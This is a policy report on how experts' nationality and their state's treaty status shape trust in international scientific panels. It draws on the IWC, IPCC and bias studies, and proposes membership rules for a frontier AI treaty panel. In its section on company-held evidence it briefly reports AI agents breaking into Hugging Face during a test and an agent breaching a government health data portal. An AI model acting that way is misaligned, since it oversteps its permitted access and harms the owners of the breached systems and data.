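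In February 2019 the committee held a workshop in Tokyo to begin a new review of those minke whales under the procedure. By 2022 its agenda instead listed an "in-depth assessment" of them, along with an assessment of North Pacific sei whales, both under the heading of stocks that no member government hunts. The change of name suggests that the committee still wanted to know how the whales were doing but no longer meant to test limits for hunting them.

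Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 agenda has an item on Japan's catch limits. The 2023 report's timetable for future reviews covers seven stocks, and Japan hunts none of them. The committee could have discussed the limits under another item, but there is no sign of a formal review. Japan had promised to send the science behind its limits by July 2019, when the hunt was due to start. The committee had already held that year's meeting by then.

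Norway and Iceland also hunt commercially, but they are members. The committee completed a review of North Atlantic minke whales in 2022 and one of North Atlantic fin whales in 2023, which covered Iceland's hunting grounds.

The committee sometimes assesses hunts by countries outside the treaty. Canada, another non-party, reported in 2023 that its hunters had taken three bowhead whales. The committee considered this report with new figures from Greenland, whose hunters take whales from the same population, and concluded that it did not need to bring its next review forward. Greenland belongs to the commission through Denmark, so a member needed this advice, whereas no member hunts the populations of minke and sei whales that Japan hunts.

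Japan has also gone beyond its 2019 statement that it would hunt only minke, Bryde's and sei whales, which it chose because the committee had found them abundant. A later leaflet from Japan's Foreign Ministry adds fin whales. Its four annual catch limits total 437 whales, and each limit is less than 1% of the estimated number in the relevant area. The committee's 2022 and 2023 agendas do not list an assessment of North Pacific fin whales, though it may have considered an estimate of their numbers under a general item.

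### What each side gains

Japan's ship provides surveys that the committee could hardly pay for on its own. The committee's entire research budget for 2009/10 was £308,320, and in 2022 the commission agreed to further cuts in its spending. Without the ship, the committee would know less about whales across much of the North Pacific, including species that nobody hunts.

In return, Japan can describe its whaling as scientific and cooperative. The foreign ministry's leaflet lists attendance at IWC meetings as a form of cooperation and links to the commission's web page on the Revised Management Procedure. A reader could easily conclude that the commission had approved Japan's catch limits, but it has not.

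The best argument against the exchange is that Japan gains some of the respectability of an international review without submitting its catch limits to one. Japan also chooses what to send, so the committee is less free to offend it. If Japan withdrew its ship after a critical report, members would have no treaty obligation to cite.

Japan says in its defence that its contribution is "essential" to conserving whales and using them sustainably. The claim is self-serving, but the case for accepting the data does not depend on it. Refusing the catch records would not save any whales, and it would make it harder for outside scientists to tell whether Japan was catching too many. The commission's earlier complaints were about killing whales for research, which Japan has stopped. Members could keep the data and correct the false impression separately by stating in each report that the committee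 has not reviewed Japan's limits.

Japan also shares its science outside the IWC. In January 2024 the institute sent four scientists to the scientific committee of NAMMCO, a smaller body formed by Norway, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and that spring it sent three to the IWC's committee. Japan and NAMMCO are developing a satellite tag for whales together. In its *Opening Statement* (2026) to NAMMCO's council, the Government of Japan praised the organisation's "remarkable achievements". If the IWC shut Japan's scientists out, they could take more of their work to NAMMCO.

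The committee's access to the Antarctic data may soon depend on a new decision by the Japanese government. Japan finished the seventh of eight planned survey seasons in early 2026, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research's *Completion of Japanese Abundance and Stock-structure Surveys in the Antarctic (JASS-A)* (2026), and the last is due in 2026/27.

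## What studies find about panel membership and trust

Japan's whale scientists stayed useful to the whaling commission after their government left it, but this one case cannot show whether people judge a finding by where its authors come from. Experiments and comparisons across many countries can test this more directly. They suggest that a scientist's country affects how relevant her work seems to people more than how sound it seems, and that panel authors may favour comments from their own governments. This research is mostly about medicine and climate change, and none of it tests what happens when an expert's state has refused to join a treaty.

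### The same research from a different country

*Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries* (Smith, 2017) reports that journals accept more papers from authors in rich English-speaking countries, and that an American affiliation can raise an author's citations by 20%. Research from those countries may be better, so these findings do not prove prejudice.

Smith describes an experiment that Matthew Harris and colleagues at Imperial College London designed to separate the two explanations. They asked 347 clinicians in England to rate the same research abstracts twice, a month apart, and switched the stated source between a poor country and a rich one. A difference between a clinician's two ratings of an abstract therefore could not be due to the quality of the research or the strictness of the reviewer.

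The stated country of origin made little difference to how strong the clinicians thought the evidence was, according to the blog Healthcare Economist. But when the research seemed to come from a rich country, they found it more relevant, overall and for three of the four abstracts, and were more likely to recommend it to a colleague.

Some of this doubt may be reasonable. A doctor in Leeds can accept that a trial in a poor country was well run and still doubt that it applies to her patients. The parties to an AI treaty might similarly trust an American expert's account of what a model can do but doubt that she has thought about the problems their own countries face.

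The effect also varies. Harris took part in a similar experiment with public health academics in the United States, where the source affected the ratings of only one abstract in four. He later co-wrote *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion*, a review of the randomised and controlled studies. In one of the experiments on peer review, papers from top universities had about 58% higher odds of a good score, but American papers did no better than others. Reviewers did not clearly favour papers from their own country, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. This fits the reaction to the UN's AI panel, whose critics attacked its members' employers and hardly mentioned their nationality.

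The people in these experiments were judging research in their own profession and had no political reason to reject it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a diplomat would judge a report partly written by citizens of a rival state.

### Comments from an author's own government

Nationality may also affect how panel members treat governments. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, studied governments' comments on the draft summary of the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions. For about 3,600 comments that each made one point about one passage, they checked whether the IPCC authors changed the text in response, and counted how many of the passage's authors came from the country that sent the comment.

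"Came from" here refers to the country where an author works. Crippa and Bayer chose this definition because an author's career depends mostly on that country's government. About 77% of the report's authors were citizens of the country where they worked.

One American comment, for example, was a question about why solar panels supplied only half as much of the world's electricity as onshore wind when the two had about the same capacity. The passage drew on two chapters with 24 authors, four of whom worked at American institutions. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity from the same capacity. This looks like a sensible correction to a confusing graph, so accepting a comment is not in itself a sign of favouritism.

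Overall, the authors acted on 31% of comments, and on 37% of American ones. In the statistical model that Crippa and Bayer prefer, the chance that the authors act on a comment rises from 43% when none of those responsible is an academic in the commenting country to 63% when about a third are. The 20-percentage-point gap matters more than either figure because the model's baseline differs from the raw average.

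Rich countries might both supply more authors and write better comments, which would produce the same pattern without any bias. Crippa and Bayer therefore compare each country with itself across passages, in effect asking whether British comments, for example, do better where more of the authors work in Britain. They also account for some passages being easier to change than others.

This removes much of the problem but not all of it. Suppose Denmark has many experts on wind power. Danish scientists may write much of the chapter on wind, and Danish officials may send unusually good comments about it. Danish comments would succeed more often on that chapter even if its authors ignored who had sent them.

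Crippa and Bayer think authors favour their home governments to help their own careers rather than because officials pressure them. Governments award prestigious appointments, and two-thirds of the 225 IPCC authors who answered their survey said the reports influence national research strategies and funding. They also point out that the pattern is clearest among academics, whereas direct pressure should work best on ministry employees.

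The second argument is weaker than it sounds. Each extra percentage point of compatriots among the authors raised a comment's chances by about 0.7 points if those compatriots were academics and 0.5 points if they worked outside research, for example in a ministry or a company. The estimate for non-researchers is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or as large as the effect for academics.

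An experiment within the survey did not confirm the result. Crippa and Bayer gave 167 IPCC authors fictional passages with fictional government comments, and randomly varied which government was named as the source of each comment. Authors were about five percentage points less likely to accept a comment attributed to their home government, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment would have needed about 400 authors to detect an effect of that size.

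Crippa and Bayer suggest that real authors decide in teams and can justify a change by pointing to the full report, while the experiment made each choice personal and easy to trace. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after getting a result they had not predicted. The safest reading is that national ties probably affect some wording in IPCC summaries, though how much is uncertain.

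If so, experts from a state outside an AI treaty could help their government without being instructed to, but only if that government could comment on drafts, as governments do at the IPCC and as their nominees do for the International AI Safety Report. Experts from states in the treaty could do the same for their own governments, so any concern the finding raises applies to them too.

### How Indian researchers saw the IPCC

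India in the 1990s is the best-studied case of a country whose experts felt left out of an international assessment. Kandlikar and Sagar (1997), in *Climate Change Science and Policy*, describe a community of fewer than a hundred climate researchers who had little money and few contacts abroad. Sagar (1999), in *Climate Change Research and Analysis in India*, reports that the research used detailed interviews, but the 1997 paper does not give their number, so it is hard to know how widely Indian researchers shared the views it reports.

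Their distrust stemmed from a 1990 estimate by the US Environmental Protection Agency that India's rice paddies emitted about 38 million tonnes of methane a year, more than a third of the world total for rice. The figure was politically awkward for India because the American government wanted climate negotiations to cover every greenhouse gas. Many people in poorer countries thought it unfair to treat methane from subsistence farming like carbon dioxide from cars.

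The agency had applied emission rates measured in Europe and North America to Indian fields. In 1991 Indian scientists began a campaign to measure the emissions themselves, with nearly 50 researchers at 17 sites. They estimated about 4 million tonnes, roughly a tenth of the American figure. In this case, their suspicion of a foreign estimate led to better data.

According to Kandlikar and Sagar, researchers elsewhere effectively ignored the Indian result. Some may have discounted it because it came from India, and others may simply not have seen it. Many Indian scientists published in Indian journals, which did not circulate widely abroad, because their colleagues could not afford foreign ones.

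Few Indians could raise such problems inside the IPCC. Its 1995 report on the physical science had three Indian authors and 158 Americans. One official at India's environment ministry handled all IPCC business along with other duties, so the IPCC sometimes failed to reach Indian experts. Personal contacts also mattered. A well-known Indian researcher told Kandlikar and Sagar that "everybody invites their friends".

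Some of the Indians who took part felt they had at least raised their concerns. Others thought contributions from poorer countries did not really shape the reports. Kandlikar and Sagar warn that a handful of people cannot represent a country as diverse as India, particularly if they have little contact with the debate at home. They also expected the neglect of Indian concerns to make international assessments less credible in India, but they did not measure whether it had.

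Frank Biermann's *Big Science, Small Impacts -- in the South?* (1999) found that international environmental assessments had limited influence on Indian policy. Biermann attributed this partly to the shortage of experts from developing countries on the panels. But global environmental problems were also low on India's political agenda, and the country had little research capacity of its own in these fields.

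The causes reinforce one another, so it is difficult to tell how much each one mattered. One Indian climate modeller, an IPCC lead author, tried for five years without success to get about $10,000 for a computer that could run global climate models. A country that cannot fund such equipment will produce less research for the IPCC to cite and fewer candidates for authorship, and its officials will have less help in using the finished report. Adding five Indian authors would have addressed only one of these problems.

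Representation has improved since then, and Tandon found that developing countries now have a record share of the IPCC's authors. But India's resistance to an early timetable for the current assessment suggests that a government can still obstruct a panel's work even when more of its region's scientists are on it.

### Why participation and acceptance go together

Comparing states that have experts on a panel with states that do not would not show whether membership builds trust. States with experts on the panel would probably use its findings more, but governments that already like a panel are also more willing to send it experts.

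Suppose 50 governments favour a panel and 50 oppose it. Forty of the supporters send an expert, and so do ten of the opponents. Whether or not they sent an expert, all the supporters use the panel's report and all the opponents ignore it.

| | Sent an expert | Sent nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, who all use the report | 40 | 10 |
| Opponents, who all ignore it | 10 | 40 |
| Share that use the report | 80% | 20% |

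States with an expert on the panel are four times as likely to use its report, although sending an expert did not change any state's opinion of the panel. A researcher could detect this lack of effect by comparing supporters of the panel that sent an expert with supporters that did not, but governments do not disclose their private opinions of a panel before it starts work.

A panel's membership and a state's support for it can also change together because of a common cause. The International AI Safety Report lost both its American nominee and American backing, and a new administration's hostility to international bodies could explain both losses.

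A country's wealth can make it hard to tell whether having authors on a panel leads the country to use the panel's reports more. Ho-Lem, Zerriffi and Kandlikar (2011), in *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why*, counted IPCC authors by country across the first four assessments. Europe and North America accounted for 73% of participation, and 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author. The size of a country's economy was one predictor of how many authors it had. Larger economies can also afford more officials and scientists to read the reports and apply them at home, so they might use the reports more even if none of their citizens had helped write them.

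Counts of this kind measure who takes part, not who trusts the result. They can also overstate how varied a panel is. Corbera's *Who writes international climate change reports?* analysed the CVs of the people who wrote an IPCC report on mitigation and found that more of them had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, although the IPCC listed them under a wider range of countries. A government that distrusts American science may not be much reassured by a panel member from its own country who trained at an American university.

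Case studies can separate some of these causes by tracing the order of events. In *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006) introduce a set of case studies from the research programme that produced the account of salience, credibility and legitimacy. In one, Stacy VanDeveer found that acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe mainly because the region's politics changed, not because the assessments did.

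In another of the cases, Liliana Andonova compared how people in Poland and Bulgaria responded to assessments commissioned by the European Union and the World Bank. She traced the differences to how the assessors had worked, from collecting the data to writing the final report. So the way a panel is run can matter, even though politics often matters more. Clark and colleagues describe the cases as a way of exploring ideas and leave others to test those ideas.

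### Scientists, officials and the public

Audiences judge panels differently, so evidence about one audience may not apply to another. The experiments on country of origin tested only clinicians and academics. There is fairly good evidence that the country research comes from sometimes affects scientists' opinion of it, and that it affects how relevant they think the research is more than how they rate its quality.

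Clark and colleagues summarise the view of some international relations theorists that governments will distrust foreign science because they assume that powerful states use it to manipulate weaker ones. On this view, the parties to a frontier AI treaty would be wary of any American on their panel, however well qualified.

The people officials meet through a panel can also influence them. *Global environmental assessments* (Riousset, Flachsland and Kowarsch, 2017) uses participants' accounts of two large assessments, one by the IPCC, to describe how the work creates contacts through which ideas spread. Participants may overrate the value of their meetings, but if they are right, officials whose state keeps them away from a panel miss some of this influence even when the state's professors still attend, as American professors do at the IPCC.

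None of these studies varied whether an expert's home state belonged to a treaty. A test of this would have to hold nationality constant. For example, a researcher could show Canadian officials a finding by an American scientist, then tell half that the United States had joined the treaty and the other half that it had refused. Both groups would know the scientist was American, so if the second group trusted the scientist less, the refusal would be the likely reason.

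Until someone runs such a test, the studies of nationality give only partial guidance. They mostly compare rich countries with poor ones, and an American or British AI expert would be from the favoured group. Her country's scientific reputation could count in her favour while its refusal to join the agreement could count against her, and we can't estimate the second effect from the first.

None of these studies examined the general public or AI. We cannot infer from English doctors' ratings of medical abstracts whether American voters would see an American on a treaty's panel as a reason to trust the panel or as someone helping foreigners regulate American companies. We also cannot infer how people in China would react to a report with both Chinese and American authors.

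## Writing a membership rule for a frontier AI treaty

Nobody has tested whether people trust a scientist less when her state has refused to join a treaty, so the drafters of a frontier AI treaty will have to choose a membership rule without that evidence. They will also find little to copy in recent proposals, because even the most detailed draft treaty has no panel of independent scientists.

### What the proposals say about experts

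That draft comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and require monitoring of large clusters of AI chips. An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the specialist work, and either country could veto its decisions.

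The article that sets up these two bodies has no rule on the nationality of the technical staff. The closest equivalent to an expert committee is the technical body's Research Controls division, which would decide what AI research to prohibit or monitor. Each party would send a representative, and non-parties would have no right to do so. This is close to a party-only rule, except that the members would represent their governments.

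Scher and colleagues had less reason to worry about experts from states outside the agreement, because they consider both the United States and China essential to any workable agreement. If both joined, most of the leading experts would probably be citizens of member states.

In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, according to CNA. The body would also keep a registry of serious incidents and eventually make it public. A second account, *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*, adds that the signatories blamed some recent incidents on poor cybersecurity practices. Neither account mentions who would sit on the body, or whether experts from states outside it could serve. Yann LeCun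 did not sign, so a body staffed by the signatories would face the same complaint about one-sided selection as the International AI Safety Report.

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI are needed in response to warnings from technology company leaders. Lawyers who accept that argument still have to decide who should advise the parties to a treaty.

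The United States and China have begun their own talks. The White House said in September that the new dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents. His remarks, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), do not mention a scientific panel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the warning channel to need dedicated technical staff, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. These staff would presumably be officials, not independent scientists.

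### A treaty without the two leading AI states

In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI. The next day President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* by Aguirre (2026), the head of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on AI. Suppose such a group concludes a treaty that neither the United States nor China joins.

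Scher and colleagues would not expect such a treaty to prevent superintelligence. They estimate that even if the United States stopped on its own, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The parties could still set safety conditions for AI sold in their markets. They might also control part of the supply chain, since only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. To use this leverage sensibly, they would need to know which models are dangerous, but most of the world's computing power would be in the two states outside the treaty.

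In a hypothetical example, the parties set up a panel of 20 scientists. A simple majority of 11 members can publish a finding, and one-third of the panel, or seven members, can ask the parties to investigate a model. The parties could instead require consensus for everything, which would let a single member block a decision. For simplicity, the only outsiders who might serve in this example are Americans and Chinese.

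### Four rules for 20 seats

Under a party-only rule, the panel has no American or Chinese members, and citizens of the parties make every decision. But a Dutch scientist who works for an American developer could serve, and if the panel decides by consensus, she could block a finding about her employer.

A one-fifth quota, the share that the EU chose for its AI panel, allows at most four outsiders on a panel of 20. The other 16 members can request an investigation or publish a finding without them. The four outsiders would need three allies to request an investigation and seven to publish a finding. They would need six to block a finding, since ten members must withhold their support to prevent a majority. However, all four could be American, which might make the panel look like an American project to Chinese officials and to some of the parties.

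A cap of two members per nationality also allows four outsiders, two American and two Chinese, so the votes work out the same way. The cap stops any one country from dominating, but it does not protect the parties as a group if more states stay out. With four non-party states, it allows eight outsiders, who could request an investigation on their own. With six, it allows 12, who could publish findings that every member from a party opposed.

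Free nomination sets no limit on the number of experts from non-party states. The parties could in theory nominate 20 Americans, though they would be unlikely to. At least three of the 15 scientists in the nuclear ban treaty's group worked in non-party states, and the same share of this panel would be four members. The danger comes from the low threshold for investigations. If seven parties each nominated an American, those seven experts could call for an investigation of a Chinese developer without persuading any other member. A party that depends on Washington for its defence might also nominate someone suggested by American officials.

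| Rule | Most Americans and Chinese on the panel | Allies they need to request an investigation (7 votes) | Allies they need to publish a finding (11 votes) | Can one of them block a consensus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party-only | 0 | – | – | No |
| One-fifth quota | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Two per nationality | 4 | 3 | 7 | Yes |
| Free nomination | 20 | None, if they hold 7 seats | None, if they hold 11 seats | Yes |

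The panel's voting rule matters more than whether it has four outsiders or none. Four outsiders can do little without help if the panel decides by majority, but a consensus rule lets any single member block a finding, including a citizen of a party. Parties that fear obstruction should therefore avoid giving anyone a veto, and let members who disagree publish their reasons alongside the finding. Opponents of the treaty will quote these dissents, and a government that wants to ignore a finding backed by 18 members could cite the two who rejected it.

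For a treaty in this position, the quota and the cap work best together, with at most four outsiders and at most two from any one state. The parties would keep control of decisions even if more states stayed out, and neither Americans nor Chinese could take all the outside seats. However, citizens of the two countries with the most expertise in frontier AI would get few seats. The parties could partly make up for this by appointing their own citizens who work at American universities, as the UN did for its panel.

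### Taiwan, dual citizens and states that leave

A nationality rule needs careful definitions to handle cases like Taiwan, which produces most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Taiwan says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

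A party-only rule would keep a Taiwanese chip engineer off the panel even if her government had accepted every obligation in the treaty. The parties could avoid this by giving citizens of any government that has accepted the obligations the same status as citizens of the parties. China would probably object to this wording and might then be less willing to join later.

Dual citizens raise a similar problem. If the treaty treats anyone with a party's passport as an insider, an American who also holds a Canadian passport takes up none of the outside seats. If it instead counts everyone with a non-party's passport as an outsider, the panel may turn away a scientist who left the United States as a baby. Under the cap, the parties could count a dual citizen towards both countries' limits. This prevents a country from gaining extra members through second passports, but it makes dual citizens harder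 to appoint.

The treaty should also cover what happens when a party leaves. Suppose the panel has four outsiders and two Canadians, and Canada withdraws. The panel then has six outsiders, which is above the quota but one short of the seven needed to request an investigation. Removing the Canadians at once would punish scientists for their government's decision. The parties could let them finish their terms, close confidential files to them on the day the withdrawal takes effect, and appoint no new outsiders until the number falls below four. Scher and colleagues would require a year's notice of withdrawal, which would give the panel time to find replacements but would also let the Canadians keep reading confidential files that their government might soon want.

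### Evidence that companies hold

Even a well-chosen panel can assess a model only if someone supplies the evidence. Until 11 October 2026, the Trump administration blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing, according to CNA. Britain is a close ally with one of the world's best-known testing institutes. A panel under a treaty the United States had rejected could hardly expect better treatment, and two American members could not lift such a block.

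The parties' best remedy is to make evidence a condition of access to their markets. A developer that wanted to sell a model in Finland, for example, would first have to give the panel its safety test results. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements.

A developer might respond by launching late in those markets, or not at all, which would deprive the parties' own citizens and businesses of the product. The American government could also forbid the disclosure, which would force the company to either leave the market or break American law. The condition also would not cover models that a company has not tried to sell. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during one of OpenAI's own tests.

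An incident registry like the one the 400 scientists proposed would fill part of this gap. Triolo points out that the American and Chinese governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents. The treaty's parties cannot create such systems in either country, but they can record attacks on their own computers. VOA reports, for example, that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. A registry based on victims' reports would need no cooperation from Washington or Beijing, but it would miss attacks that nobody noticed and dangerous behaviour that a developer contained.

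### Secret test results

Some evidence is too sensitive to publish. A test report may include ways to get round a model's safeguards or a method that a rival company could copy.

Governments may also hold results that they cannot pass on. Scher and colleagues explain that, under a common rule in intelligence-sharing, a government that receives secret information may not disclose it without the supplying government's permission. If Britain received American test results on those terms, a British panel member who worked at its institute might know that a model had failed a test but be unable to tell the rest of the panel.

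The usual way to protect confidential material is to restrict it to some of the members. On a panel of 20, three members could read the confidential file and give the other 17 a summary. The EU's panel already allows only three people to see developers' documents. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials of the technical body test the models themselves, and the parties may receive only a summary of the results.

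The drawback is that 17 scientists have to vote on evidence they cannot check. The panel could reduce this problem by choosing three readers from different countries and having each write an assessment before they discuss it. If the assessments conflicted, the other members would at least know that the evidence was open to dispute.

Parties would have good reason not to make an American or Chinese member one of the three who read the file, because they could not rely on her government to act if she leaked it. She could still vote on the finding, since she would know as much about the file as the 16 other members who had not read it.

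The developer's home state might release some files only to readers it trusted. Scher and colleagues address a similar problem with inspections of suspected secret sites by requiring inspectors approved by both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection. The panel could likewise keep a list of readers acceptable to both the treaty parties and the home state. This would get the panel more files, but the home state could reject readers because they were good at finding problems, or delay the list for months.

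### When the law stops an expert from speaking

An American member may break the law by answering a foreign colleague's question. The United States treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even within the country, and the person sharing it may need a licence. Scher and colleagues suggest using this rule to contain dangerous AI research. They also mention a stricter precedent in American nuclear law, which makes some information secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. If Congress extended that principle to AI, an American professor might be unable to discuss her own ideas with the panel. Chinese secrecy law could restrict Chinese members in similar ways.

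Published research is generally exempt from American export controls, so a panel that only reviews the literature runs little legal risk. A member who has worked on unpublished methods would face more. The simplest protection is to let any member decline to answer without giving a reason, and to note in the report that the panel could not obtain some evidence. Colleagues may still guess why an expert on one training method has stopped talking about it. She could apply for an export licence before the meeting, but that would let her government decide what the panel hears.

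The treaty's own limits on sharing research could also hinder the panel. The draft by Scher and colleagues bars parties from sharing prohibited research, including by teaching it, publishing it or helping people to collaborate on it. A panel could not easily judge whether a new training method was dangerous without describing it to its members, including any from states outside the treaty. The parties would need to write an exemption for the panel's work. The exemption should be narrow, or a non-party government could use a seat on the panel to learn the methods that the parties had agreed not to spread.

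### Company employees

The people who know most about frontier models usually work for the companies that build them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, of whom only a few hundred may be critical to frontier development. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences. A panel that bars company employees can still recruit from many scientists, but few of its members will have recently trained a frontier model.

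Barring current employees is still the right choice for a panel that can trigger investigations, because a member could otherwise help decide whether to investigate her own employer. The panel can invite employees to give evidence and answer questions, then discuss the matter without them, as the whaling commission's review panels did with the scientists behind Japan's research hunts. Employees might say less in front of their employer's critics than they would tell fellow panel members over several years.

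Former employees and professors with company grants could remain members but stand aside from cases that involve those companies. As on the EU's panel, each recusal would make a fixed majority harder to reach. The treaty could instead require a majority of those entitled to vote. If five of the 20 members stood aside, eight people could then issue a finding in the panel's name, so the report should state how many took part.

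A former employee may also have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Scher and colleagues propose voiding such agreements when someone reports a treaty violation. That provision would be powerful if the United States joined, but in this example it has not, so an American court would have no treaty obligation to follow it. The parties could promise to pay her legal costs but could not guarantee that she would win.

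### Pressure from the home state

A government that rejects the treaty may not want its citizens to advise the parties. It can order its employees to stay away, as the United States did with the IPCC, and pressure other scientists through their research grants or freedom to travel.

The panel can bypass a hostile government by accepting nominations from universities, as the IPCC does. This would probably work better for Americans than for Chinese, because most Chinese universities are public institutions under close political control, and few would nominate a professor against the government's wishes. A panel that relied on universities could fill both its American places but neither of its Chinese ones. The parties could approach Chinese scientists abroad directly, though those with family in China would still be vulnerable to government pressure.

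A more ambitious remedy would be to give panel members the protections that Scher and colleagues propose for whistleblowers. Parties would have to protect members and their relatives from dismissal, harassment, visa cancellation and restrictions on movement, and would also offer asylum. Only the parties would have to honour these protections, so they would help an American working in Paris much more than one working in Boston. They could also provoke the home state, which might see an offer of asylum as an invitation to defect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk in paying whistleblowers.

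Pressure from home governments is also a reason to be careful about publishing dissents. If the panel names the members who disagreed, readers can work out who agreed, so the Chinese government could identify a Chinese member who supported a finding against a Chinese company. The panel could instead publish the objections and the number of objectors without names. That protects members less well when only two of them are Chinese and the objection uses arguments the Chinese government often makes. Anonymity would also make it harder for outsiders to notice a member who always sided with her government.

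Some states might offer to send an official with their scientist. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese officials interview researchers to check for banned work, and the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. Such oversight makes sense when a foreign government is questioning someone. At a panel meeting, the scientist would need little protection, and the official would report what she said. The panel should refuse such offers, even if the state then keeps its scientist at home.
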